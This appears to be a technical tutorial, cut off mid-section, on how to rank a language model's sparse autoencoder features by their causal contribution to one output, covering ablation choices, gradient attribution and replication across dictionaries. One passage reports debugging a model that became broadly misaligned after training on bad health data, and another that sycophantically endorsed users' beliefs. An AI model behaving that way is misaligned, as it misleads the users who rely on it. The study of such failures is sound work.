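# Evaluating which internal features explain a model's output on a given input

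## What a feature is and what it means to rank features for one output

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The model computes the logits by passing the text through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. At each position, the model keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Any information that affects the output passes through these vectors, so an explanation of the output usually starts by breaking them into parts.

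Single neurons make poor building blocks for such an explanation because one neuron typically responds to many unrelated concepts. The *circuit-tracer* paper (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to pressure on models to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. Since 2023, researchers have mostly avoided the problem by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few learned directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. These directions are the features, and many have a recognizable theme. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that is most strongly active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

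Dozens or hundreds of features are active on any one token, but Hanna and colleagues point out that "not all active features are causally relevant to model behavior". To explain a particular answer, one therefore needs to rank the active features by their influence on it and have some way to check the ranking. This is much like evaluating a search engine, where someone has to decide which documents are relevant to a query before anyone can tell whether the engine ranked them well.

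### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on vectors from one place in a language model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and their notation is standard. An encoder takes a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers and computes

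$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),$$

and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the result:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ are learned during training. The list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Nearly all of them are zero because the function $\sigma$ in Gemma Scope sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, and the training objective penalizes the number of non-zero entries. The objective also penalizes the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

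Each of the $M$ entries is one feature. Its *activation* $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a number saying how strongly the feature is present at this token. Its *decoder direction* $\mathbf{d}_i$, the $i$-th column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, is the vector that the feature adds, scaled by the activation. To take a feature out at one token, one subtracts $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the residual stream, as Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, spell out. (Many papers, *Gemma Scope* among them, write "latent" for the learned unit and keep "feature" for the concept that the unit may or may not match.)

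The reconstruction is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the full vector as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where the *error term* $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is whatever the SAE failed to capture. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report only that the reconstruction explained at least 65%, which leaves room for a much larger remainder. Nor is the remainder harmless noise: when Marks and colleagues dropped the error terms of the residual stream from their explanations, the model's performance collapsed.

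A feature ranking can therefore cover only the part of the computation that the dictionary captured. Keeping the error term in the calculation while ranking the features is a sensible precaution. Marks and colleagues score the error term alongside the features, as one more component. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) inserts the SAE in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged but still lets gradients flow through the features.

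### The number to explain

The question "Why did the model answer this?" is too vague to compute with, so ranking features requires a single number that depends on the model's output, called the *output score*. Common choices are the log-probability of the token the model produced, or that token's logit minus the logit of a specified alternative.

The choice can turn a ranking upside down. Take a prompt that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use as an example: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The model continues with "Mary". Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary has only three tokens and that two features matter. Feature A marks that a name comes next and adds 2 to the logits of both names. Feature B marks that John is already the giver and takes 2 off the logit of "John". The numbers are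 invented, but the softmax does the rest:

| | Logit "Mary" | Logit "John" | Logit "the" | Log-probability of "Mary" | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features present | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.41 | 2 |
| Without feature A | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1.35 | 2 |
| Without feature B | 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.86 | 0 |

By log-probability, feature A matters more, with a drop of 0.94 against 0.45 for feature B. By logit difference, feature A has no effect and feature B accounts for the whole gap. Neither ranking is wrong. Log-probability is used to explain why the model wrote "Mary" rather than any other token, including "the", while logit difference is used to explain why it wrote "Mary" rather than "John".

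Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when scores disagree, partly because contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in logits. Log-probability levels off once the answer is already the model's top guess. Plain probability is worse, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can rise because the alternative's logit fell, even if the answer's logit didn't rise, so it's worth looking at the two logits separately.

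*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much the choice of output score matters in a real model. It ranked the tokens in each of 120 question prompts by their influence on the same produced token, once using that token's logit as the output score and once using its log-probability. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical orders, and shared on average 60% of their top five tokens. The exact figures don't carry over to SAE features, because the study ranked prompt tokens, but the choice of score probably affects feature rankings too.

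Researchers explained outputs against a named alternative before SAEs were applied to language models. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) adapted existing methods for scoring input tokens to explain why a model predicts one token and not another. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the same idea to model failures on benchmarks, comparing the wrong token with a plausible alternative. Templeton and colleagues applied it to features. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and explained the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany". The most influential features concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look very much like the chain of facts needed to complete the prompt. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.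 With some other baseline tokens, they found features broadly related to trivia questions or places, which perhaps steered the model toward naming a city.

To score a longer answer, one can add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, or compare that total with the total for a different answer to the same prompt.

### The ranking task and its size

Given one input, one output score and one dictionary (or one per layer), the task is to rank every pair of a feature and a token where that feature is active by the pair's contribution to the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines that contribution as the difference between the model's predictions with and without the feature's activation at that token.

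Some decisions remain even then. Shu and colleagues average over tokens to get one figure per feature, which is easier to read but hides a feature that matters at a single position. They also keep only features with a positive influence, while Marks and colleagues select by absolute size. A feature that made the answer much less likely would therefore rank near the top of Marks's list and be missing from Shu's. When the model has already written part of its answer, the evaluator must also decide whether to count features on those tokens. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, against 25% for the user's question, so readers could misread a ranking that doesn't specify whether those tokens count.

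With 100 active features per token in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, a 200-token text has 100 × 200 × 26 = 520,000 candidate feature-token pairs. A hundred active features per token is realistic. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical range of 20 to 200, which would put the count between 104,000 and just over a million. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models with targets of 10 or 100 active features.

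With the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,400 features each, the same text has some 85 million possible pairs. Because activations are sparse, only about 0.6% of these pairs, or roughly half a million, are active. If each active pair needed its own run of the model, explaining one token would take almost an hour and a half at a hundred runs a second.

An analyst who knows which positions matter can consider fewer pairs. For prompts like the one about John and Mary, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* considers only features at the three names and the final token. Using four positions instead of 200 would leave 10,400 pairs. This works for prompts built from a template, where the relevant positions are known in advance, but it is much less safe for explaining, say, an invented fact in the summary of a long document.

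### Questions that sound similar

A feature's meaning depends on all the texts on which it is active. Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and having a language model summarize them. Liu and Deng object that such a summary describes when a feature is active but not what it changes in the computation. Even a correct account of both would not establish the feature's role in a particular answer. When Templeton and colleagues changed their prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, with the completion "Boston", the California feature had little effect, even though its meaning had not changed.

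The overall quality of a *dictionary* is also separate from how well its features are ranked for one output. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs on properties of the whole dictionary, such as how faithfully it preserves the model's behavior and how cleanly it separates concepts. The features of a good dictionary can still be ranked badly. The two are related, though, because a poor dictionary tends to leave more of the effect in the error term, where it can't be attributed to any feature.

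Ranking features for one output is most easily confused with *steering*, which means adding a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, distinguish the features that could cause a given answer from those that actually did. Steering with a feature that is inactive on the prompt may be very effective at changing the answer, even though that feature played no part in producing the original one.

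Choosing features is hard even when the only goal is steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features work well when the tokens they promote match their effect on the generated text, and poorly when they mainly track tokens in the input, however relevant they look. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features most correlated with a behavior is not the best choice either. Researchers still often use steering to check a ranking. It is reasonable supporting evidence, but it tests what a feature can do when someone turns it up, which is not quite what a ranking is meant to measure.

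### Uses of a ranking, and ways to make one

The most direct use of ranking features is debugging. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had started to misbehave more broadly because it was trained on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and ranked features by how much more they contributed to the bad answers. They then did the same for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. A feature associated with outrage and extreme rhetoric ranked first in both cases, and steering with it produced both kinds of bad behavior. The dictionary had about two million features, so they would have had little hope of finding this one by testing each of them.

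Other researchers use the ranking to choose which features to include in a *circuit*, a graph that shows how features in earlier layers feed later ones and finally the output. A ranking can also help a person audit a model for something it should not be using. Marks and colleagues examined a classifier that was supposed to tell professors from nurses but had learned to rely on gender. A person reviewed the influential features and removed those unrelated to profession. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

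The scores used to rank features fall into three families. Activation strength measures how strongly a feature is present and does not use the output. The ablation effect is the change in the output score when one removes or replaces a feature's contribution and runs the rest of the model. Gradient attribution estimates that change for all features at once from the slope of the output score. On the Sacramento prompt, the Lakers feature was among the top five by ablation effect but only 70th by activation strength.

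## Measuring a feature's effect by removing it

The ablation effect is the most direct of the three scores because it is measured by changing the feature and rerunning the model. Researchers therefore often use it as the ground truth for checking scores that take less compute. However, "removing a feature" can mean several operations, and the choice among them sometimes changes which feature scores highest.

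### One ablation, step by step

Take a prompt, the token the model produced, an output score and an SAE for one layer. Measuring the effect of feature $i$ at one token takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the output score and the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ at the chosen layer and token.
2. Encode $\mathbf{x}$ with the SAE to get the activations $f_j(\mathbf{x})$, and store the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
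3. Change $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ to some other value $a$ and leave the other activations alone.
4. Decode the altered list and add the stored error term back.
5. Put the resulting vector $\mathbf{x}'$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$, run the remaining layers and read the output score again.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) uses this procedure, though it reads the activations of features in the next layer rather than an output score. Everything except feature $i$ cancels, so steps 2 to 4 reduce to

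$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(a - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The ablation effect is then

$$\Delta_i = F(\mathbf{x}') - F(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $F$ is the rest of the model up to the output score. A negative $\Delta_i$ means that the feature was supporting the output. If the answer is several tokens long, the second run should use the original answer as its text. Otherwise the model may write something else, and the two scores would no longer refer to the same answer.

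Removing a feature can make an output more or less likely. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Gemma 2 9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting one feature to zero at every token but the first raised the probability to 0.403, so the feature had been making that answer less likely. Removing a different feature barely changed the probability, although the edit to the model's vectors was four times larger. They chose the example after seeing their results, but it shows that a large edit can have a small effect.

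Some researchers drop the error term. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), for instance, replaces the model's own vector with the SAE's reconstruction, then sets one feature to a fixed value. The effect becomes $F(\hat{\mathbf{x}}') - F(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$. This measures the effect in a slightly different model, one that runs on reconstructions and may not produce the output in question. Keeping the error term seems clearly better for explaining the original model's output.

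It's also easy to mix the two versions by mistake and compare the ablated reconstruction with the untouched model. This adds the same constant, $F(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - F(\mathbf{x})$, to every feature's effect, which leaves a ranking by signed effect unchanged but can reorder a ranking by absolute size.

### What to put in the feature's place

The three usual choices of $a$ correspond to different counterfactual questions:

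| Method | Edited vector $\mathbf{x}'$ | What would the score be if the feature... |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | were absent here? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbf{x} - \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}) - \bar{f}_i\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | were at its average level? |
| Patching | $\mathbf{x} - \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}) - f_i(\mathbf{x}^{\text{src}})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | were as active as in a second prompt? |

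Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the feature's average activation over some reference text, and $\mathbf{x}^{\text{src}}$ is the vector at the matching token of a second, "source" prompt. Every other feature at that layer and token keeps its original activation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the common objection to zero ablation that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be neutral for the model. The objection is strong for attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), because their outputs are almost never exactly zero. It is weaker for SAE features, which are zero on most tokens. Even so, a zero value for this feature may never have occurred in training together with everything else that is active on the prompt.

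Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information that the model needs, or it can "spoof" the later layers by inserting information that is wrong or inconsistent with the rest. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model relied on the component. To estimate how much of the damage comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts performance least for attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, this constant caused only 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from the standard methods was spoofing.

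Replacing a feature's activation with the least harmful constant doesn't work for explaining a single output. With only one prompt, that constant is the activation the feature already had, so every feature would get an effect of zero.

Zero and mean ablation should nearly agree for a feature that is rarely active, because its average activation is close to zero, but they can disagree badly for one that is active almost everywhere. Suppose one feature has activation 10 and average 9, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the log-probability of the answer. A second feature has activation 3 and average 0.02, and each unit adds 0.2. If effects are linear, zero ablation changes the log-probability by −1.0 for the first feature and −0.6 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Mean ablation changes it by −0.1 and about −0.6, which reverses the order because the first feature's activation on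 this input is close to its average.

Experiments on other model parts show the same dependence on the average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drop in accuracy when units are set to zero with the drop when the same units are set to their means. The correlation between the two drops was 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages were often far from zero.

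The two methods can give opposite answers, depending on the value that replaces a head's output. An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested which attention head drives an SAE feature that is active on repeated phrases. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%. Replacing the output with its average instead raised the activation by 7%, and no other head in the layer had a large effect either. The experiment covered only one layer, and the figures came from one run.

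Patching is more targeted. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda describe several possible source prompts, including "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of fact, and an Italian version, which changes the language but keeps the landmark. If a feature is equally active in both prompts, patching it has an effect of exactly zero, however much the output depends on it. In the invented example with John and Mary, patching from a prompt with two other names would measure no effect for the feature that marks that a name comes next, just as the logit difference does.

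Li and Janson found that, on the prompts with two names, the ranking from patching had a rank correlation of 0.825 with the one from mean ablation but only 0.590 with the one from zero ablation. They think patching, where it is possible, may be the best of the earlier methods, because a similar prompt causes less spoofing. But patching needs two prompts that match at almost every token, and there is often no natural second prompt for an invented fact in the summary of a long document.

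A reasonable default is to use zero ablation for arbitrary inputs and patching when the question contains a clear contrast. Mean ablation is a quick check on features that are active on a large share of tokens. It requires a careful choice of reference text, because averaging only over prompts about two people in a store would preserve everything those prompts have in common.

### The token at which a feature is removed

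A feature is usually active at many tokens, and its effect differs between them. To report an ablation effect for the feature in general, researchers have to choose where to measure it, and they usually choose the token in a body of text where the feature is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE. A second SAE for the same layer assigns slightly different activations, so the maximum may be at a different token. Two papers can then report different effects for the same feature just because they measured at different tokens.

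To isolate this problem, Noël trained six SAEs on the same layer from the same random starting weights, so that feature 500, for example, starts as the same direction in all six. They were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations at each token. One was the reference. Two had to keep their decoder directions close to the starting values, one more tightly than the other. Of the remaining three, one had a learning rate ten times lower, one had half as many active features per token, and one was trained on the same text in a different order. Noël did this for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, removed features by zero ablation while keeping the error term, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

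On 384 passages of 512 tokens each, two dictionaries gave the same token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. Choosing at random among the tokens where the feature was active would have given 3.5% agreement in Gemma 2 2B, so the agreement was better than chance but still poor. Agreement in Gemma 2 2B fell from 18.1% with 96 passages to 10.0% with 1,536, because a longer text has more tokens where the maximum can occur.

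Noël then split the variation in measured effects into parts. The part of interest is the feature-by-dictionary share, which is large when a feature looks important in one dictionary and unimportant in another. A reader would normally take it as real disagreement between dictionaries. The comparison covered 93 features in the first model and 53 in the second, each measured at six tokens:

| Feature-by-dictionary share of variance | Each dictionary's own top tokens | Same tokens for all dictionaries |
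|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

So most of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of token. The size of the drop depends somewhat on how one picks the shared tokens. Noël's first rule favored tokens at which all six dictionaries had high activations. A second rule, which didn't favor them, again gave 0.0% (too small to tell from zero) for Gemma 2 2B, but 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B.

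The shared-token results only cover features that were active in every dictionary at common tokens, where position matters least. These were also small SAEs, trained on 12 million tokens each, but that doesn't explain the disagreement about tokens. Among six of Google's released Gemma Scope dictionaries, Noël found that matched features had the same top token in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair. Even for features with almost identical decoder directions, agreement only reached about 60%.

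Noël proposes four rules for reporting an ablation effect. The first is to state the token position and the number of positions measured for each feature. None of the five papers Noël checked for this states a general rule for positions, although Templeton and colleagues name the single token they used in their case studies.

The second rule is to divide the effect by the size of the edit, because removing a strongly active feature changes the vector more. Dividing by edit size reversed one of Noël's comparisons. Rarely active features in a trained dictionary had about 0.68 times the effect of comparable features in an untrained one, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of edit.

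Third, one should leave out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. One released SAE dictionary reconstructs that marker so badly that including it lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. The last rule is to repeat the measurement with dictionaries trained under different settings and report the range.

Choosing where to measure a feature's effect is simpler when the input is fixed in advance, as it is when ranking features for one output. The only candidate tokens are those in the prompt and perhaps the answer, so there is no need to search a large body of text for a representative one. If each feature-token pair is ranked separately, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a position at all. The choice still matters if the evaluator represents each feature by its effect at the token where it is most active. To get one figure per feature, it's safer to remove the feature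 at all tokens in a single run, as Guo and colleagues do.

Features should be ranked by the undivided effect of removing them, because a feature's activation on this prompt is part of how much it contributed. The rule about dividing by the size of the edit doesn't carry over well, since the divided effect measures how sensitive the output is to a standard-sized change. The rules on special tokens and on repeating the measurement still apply.

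Noël's results also give a good reason to measure a feature's effect on the input being explained instead of relying on one measured elsewhere. In a run with 96 passages, differences between tokens for the same feature and dictionary accounted for 67.4% of the variance in effect, more than the feature, the dictionary and their interaction combined. Noël found no simple predictor of which tokens gave large effects. Activation strength and position in the text together explained about 0.5% of these differences.

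Noël's measure of change in the next-token probabilities has no sign, so unlike a signed output score, it can't distinguish a feature that supports the answer from one that suppresses it. Removing a feature raised the probability of the model's top token in 46% of Noël's measurements.

### Large effects that come from the dictionary

A feature can have a large, correctly measured ablation effect and still explain little about how the model works. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using several random seeds for each. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's average loss on ordinary text. They then checked whether the top 50 features had counterparts in SAEs from other seeds, counting two as matched if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least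 0.7.

Even the most important features often have no match in another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In five of the ten models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Pythia models of three sizes, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match. In the two Gemma 2 models, however, 87% and 92% of the top features had a match.

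The cause is *massive activations*, which are enormous values that many language models produce in a few dimensions of their vectors, at a few tokens such as the first. As a result, most of the variation between vectors can lie along a single direction, the first principal component. This component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied. An SAE has to reconstruct it accurately to do well in training. But the TopK objective limits only the number of active features, so the SAE can build the component from several features in infinitely many equally good ways, and each training run ends up with a different one.

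A small example shows why removing one of these features does so much damage. Suppose the component has length 100 along a direction $\mathbf{v}$, and the SAE builds it from two features whose decoder directions lie 60° to either side of $\mathbf{v}$:

$$100\,\mathbf{v} = 100\,(0.5\,\mathbf{v} + 0.866\,\mathbf{u}) + 100\,(0.5\,\mathbf{v} - 0.866\,\mathbf{u}).$$

The sideways parts, along $\mathbf{u}$, cancel. Removing only the first feature leaves $50\,\mathbf{v} - 86.6\,\mathbf{u}$, so the edit introduces a large sideways vector that was never in the model's own activations. Removing both features would remove the component and leave nothing sideways.

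Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the first principal component, which left the SAE's reconstruction of that component intact. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing whole features. The features responsible made up only about 1% of those in use.

The more thorough of two proposed remedies is to subtract the first principal component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The other remedy, which works on an existing SAE, is to leave out of the ranking every feature whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with the first principal component. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of features and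 raised the share with a match to between 77.5% and 96%. In GPT-2, the average effect among the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so the excluded features had accounted for most of the top 50's effect.

A feature can be useful even if another training run doesn't reproduce it, so the sharing rate alone doesn't show that the original rankings were bad. Delisle and Tan also selected features from each ranking and tried to use them to flip the model's choice between "is" and "are" after a change of subject. Features from the original ranking never flipped the choice in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B, while those from the cleaned ranking flipped it in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. These rates are low, but they suggest that the excluded features had displaced more meaningful ones in the original ranking.

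Changing the replacement value helps only sometimes. Mean ablation gave almost the same poor sharing as zero ablation, while replacing each non-zero activation with another non-zero activation of the same feature raised sharing to 83% in GPT-2 but only to 27.5% in Pythia 1.4B. The training objective matters more. In all eight models tested, SAEs that penalize the total size of the activations had at least 95% of their top features matched, because features that cancel need larger activations to build the component.

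These rankings were averaged over a body of text and left out the error term, so it's unclear how often such features would top a ranking for one output. The mechanism should still operate, because subtracting one of two canceling features leaves the same sideways vector with or without the error term. Leaving out the first token helps in some models. It cut the component's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Checking the decoder directions takes little compute and is worth doing either way.

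### The same ablation in another dictionary

Matching decoder directions doesn't establish that two features have the same effect. They might point the same way but be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly, although for models that process images. Li removed a feature, separately removed its closest match in an SAE from another seed, and compared the resulting changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the model's output:

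$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

The sums run over a set of images, and a pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. A match whose effect was in the same direction but half the size would barely pass.

The share of matched pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions, so the test isn't trivially easy to pass. In the setting with the lowest rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their decoder directions and encoder directions both matched well. Comparing what the two features add to the vectors at the edited layer predicted the outcome better, and was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. This comparison takes little compute because it doesn't require running the later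 layers. It could also serve as a first screen for language models, although Li did not test any.

When an ablation is repeated, its effect can also keep the same sign but vary a lot in size. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) repeats several ablations using SAEs trained with four different seeds. Removing one feature raised the neutrino model's predicted error by between 0.19 and 0.61 in all four SAEs. A weaker feature's effect was −0.059 in the first SAE and below the threshold for counting as an effect in the other three.

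Differences between families of SAEs may be larger still. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active on a single word and its variants, which makes them easy to compare across dictionaries. Zero ablation significantly lowered the word's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer. With SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, however, the word's rank recovered to within twice its original value 96% to 98% of the time, while ablating features from two other families had more lasting effects. Cho and colleagues suspect that the training recipe causes this difference, since the type of activation function didn't explain it.

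Researchers should be cautious about treating "this feature caused the answer" as a claim about the model alone. That claim becomes more plausible if a feature with the same meaning in a second dictionary also has a large effect. Requiring the same feature number or exactly the same effect size would be too strict.

### What an ablation effect is ground truth for

For a fixed prompt, dictionary, replacement value and output score, ablation measures the change in the score exactly, apart from rounding error. This makes it a sound standard for testing estimates of the same change that take less compute, such as gradient attribution.

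A test of a feature's estimated effect has to use the same intervention as the estimate. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that did well when the test replaced activations with those from another input did much worse when the test set activations to zero. A poor result on one kind of ablation is weak evidence of how well a method estimates the effect of another kind.

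An ablation effect may not show how much the model *relied* on a feature, because other components may compensate when it is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so the measured effect was only about 30% of that contribution. Removing a backup component alone can also have almost no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations identify known backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, zero ablation scored 0.603 and mean ablation scored 0.753. A near-zero effect therefore doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, and adding up single effects doesn't give the effect of removing several features together.

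An ablation effect also cannot confirm that a feature's label is right or show how the feature behaves on other prompts. When features cancel each other out, as in Delisle and Tan's experiments, a large effect may reflect the dictionary more than the model.

Because so many choices affect the result, an evaluator should fix them before looking at any ranking:

- The output score, the exact answer tokens it covers, and the alternative answer if there is one.
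- The dictionary and layers, and whether the error term stays in (for explaining the original model's output, it should).
- The replacement value, together with the reference text for mean ablation or the source prompt for patching.
- The tokens to edit: one at a time or all at once, and with or without the first token, other special tokens and the model's own earlier output.
- Whether to rank by signed or absolute effect, and whether to divide by the size of the edit.
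- The rule for excluding or flagging features that line up with the first principal component.
- The numerical precision, and the smallest effect that counts as different from zero. Delisle and Tan had to rerun one ablation because the numbers overflowed in a 16-bit format.
- Which other dictionaries to repeat the measurement with, and what counts as the same feature in them.

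## Estimating the effect from gradients

Ablating each active feature separately takes one model run per feature-token pair, or about half a million runs for a 200-token text. Gradients give an estimate of all these effects from one forward pass and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the output score changes linearly as the feature's activation falls. This assumption is often close to true, but the estimate can be badly wrong for a feature whose effect has leveled off. Most of the methods below try to correct that error with far fewer runs than ablating each feature would take.

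### The straight-line estimate

Suppose one moves feature $i$'s activation to some value $t$ and holds everything else at that layer and token fixed. The output score becomes

$$g(t) = F\big(\mathbf{x} + (t - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

At $t = f_i(\mathbf{x})$ this is the original score, and at $t = 0$ it is the score after zero ablation. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve $g$ with its tangent at the observed activation. By the chain rule, the slope of that tangent is $\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\nabla F(\mathbf{x})$ is the gradient of the output score with respect to the model's vector. So

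$$\Delta_i = g(0) - g\big(f_i(\mathbf{x})\big) \approx -f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big(\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

Researchers usually drop the minus sign and call the result gradient times activation. It estimates how much the score would fall without the feature, so a positive value means the feature supported the output.

For mean ablation, the activation moves to its average $\bar f_i$ instead of zero, and the estimated fall is

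$$\big(f_i(\mathbf{x}) - \bar f_i\big)\,\big(\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

Replacing $\bar f_i$ with the activation from a source prompt gives the estimate for patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this version, and many papers call the whole family "attribution patching".

One backward pass is enough because $\nabla F(\mathbf{x})$ is the same for every feature at a given layer and token. Backpropagation computes this gradient for every vector as it works back through the layers from the output score. Scoring a feature then takes one dot product between the gradient and the feature's decoder direction, plus one multiplication. For the 520,000 pairs in Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, the dot products take about 1.2 billion multiplications. A single forward pass over 200 tokens takes several hundred billion, so scoring adds little computation. Nanda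 estimated that the method would reduce computation 30,000-fold even for a much coarser task, scoring every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The gradient is computed at the model's own activation vector rather than at the SAE's reconstruction, so the error term, which is the difference between the two, is kept. The dot product of the error term with the gradient gives it a score, which can be ranked alongside the features' scores.

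### Features that could push the output and features that did

The bare gradient $\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ also ranks features, but it answers a different question. It measures how fast the output score would rise if one added a little of the feature, whether or not the feature is present. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend the gradient for finding features to steer with, and gradient times activation for finding those that caused an answer. Three invented features show how far apart the two can be:

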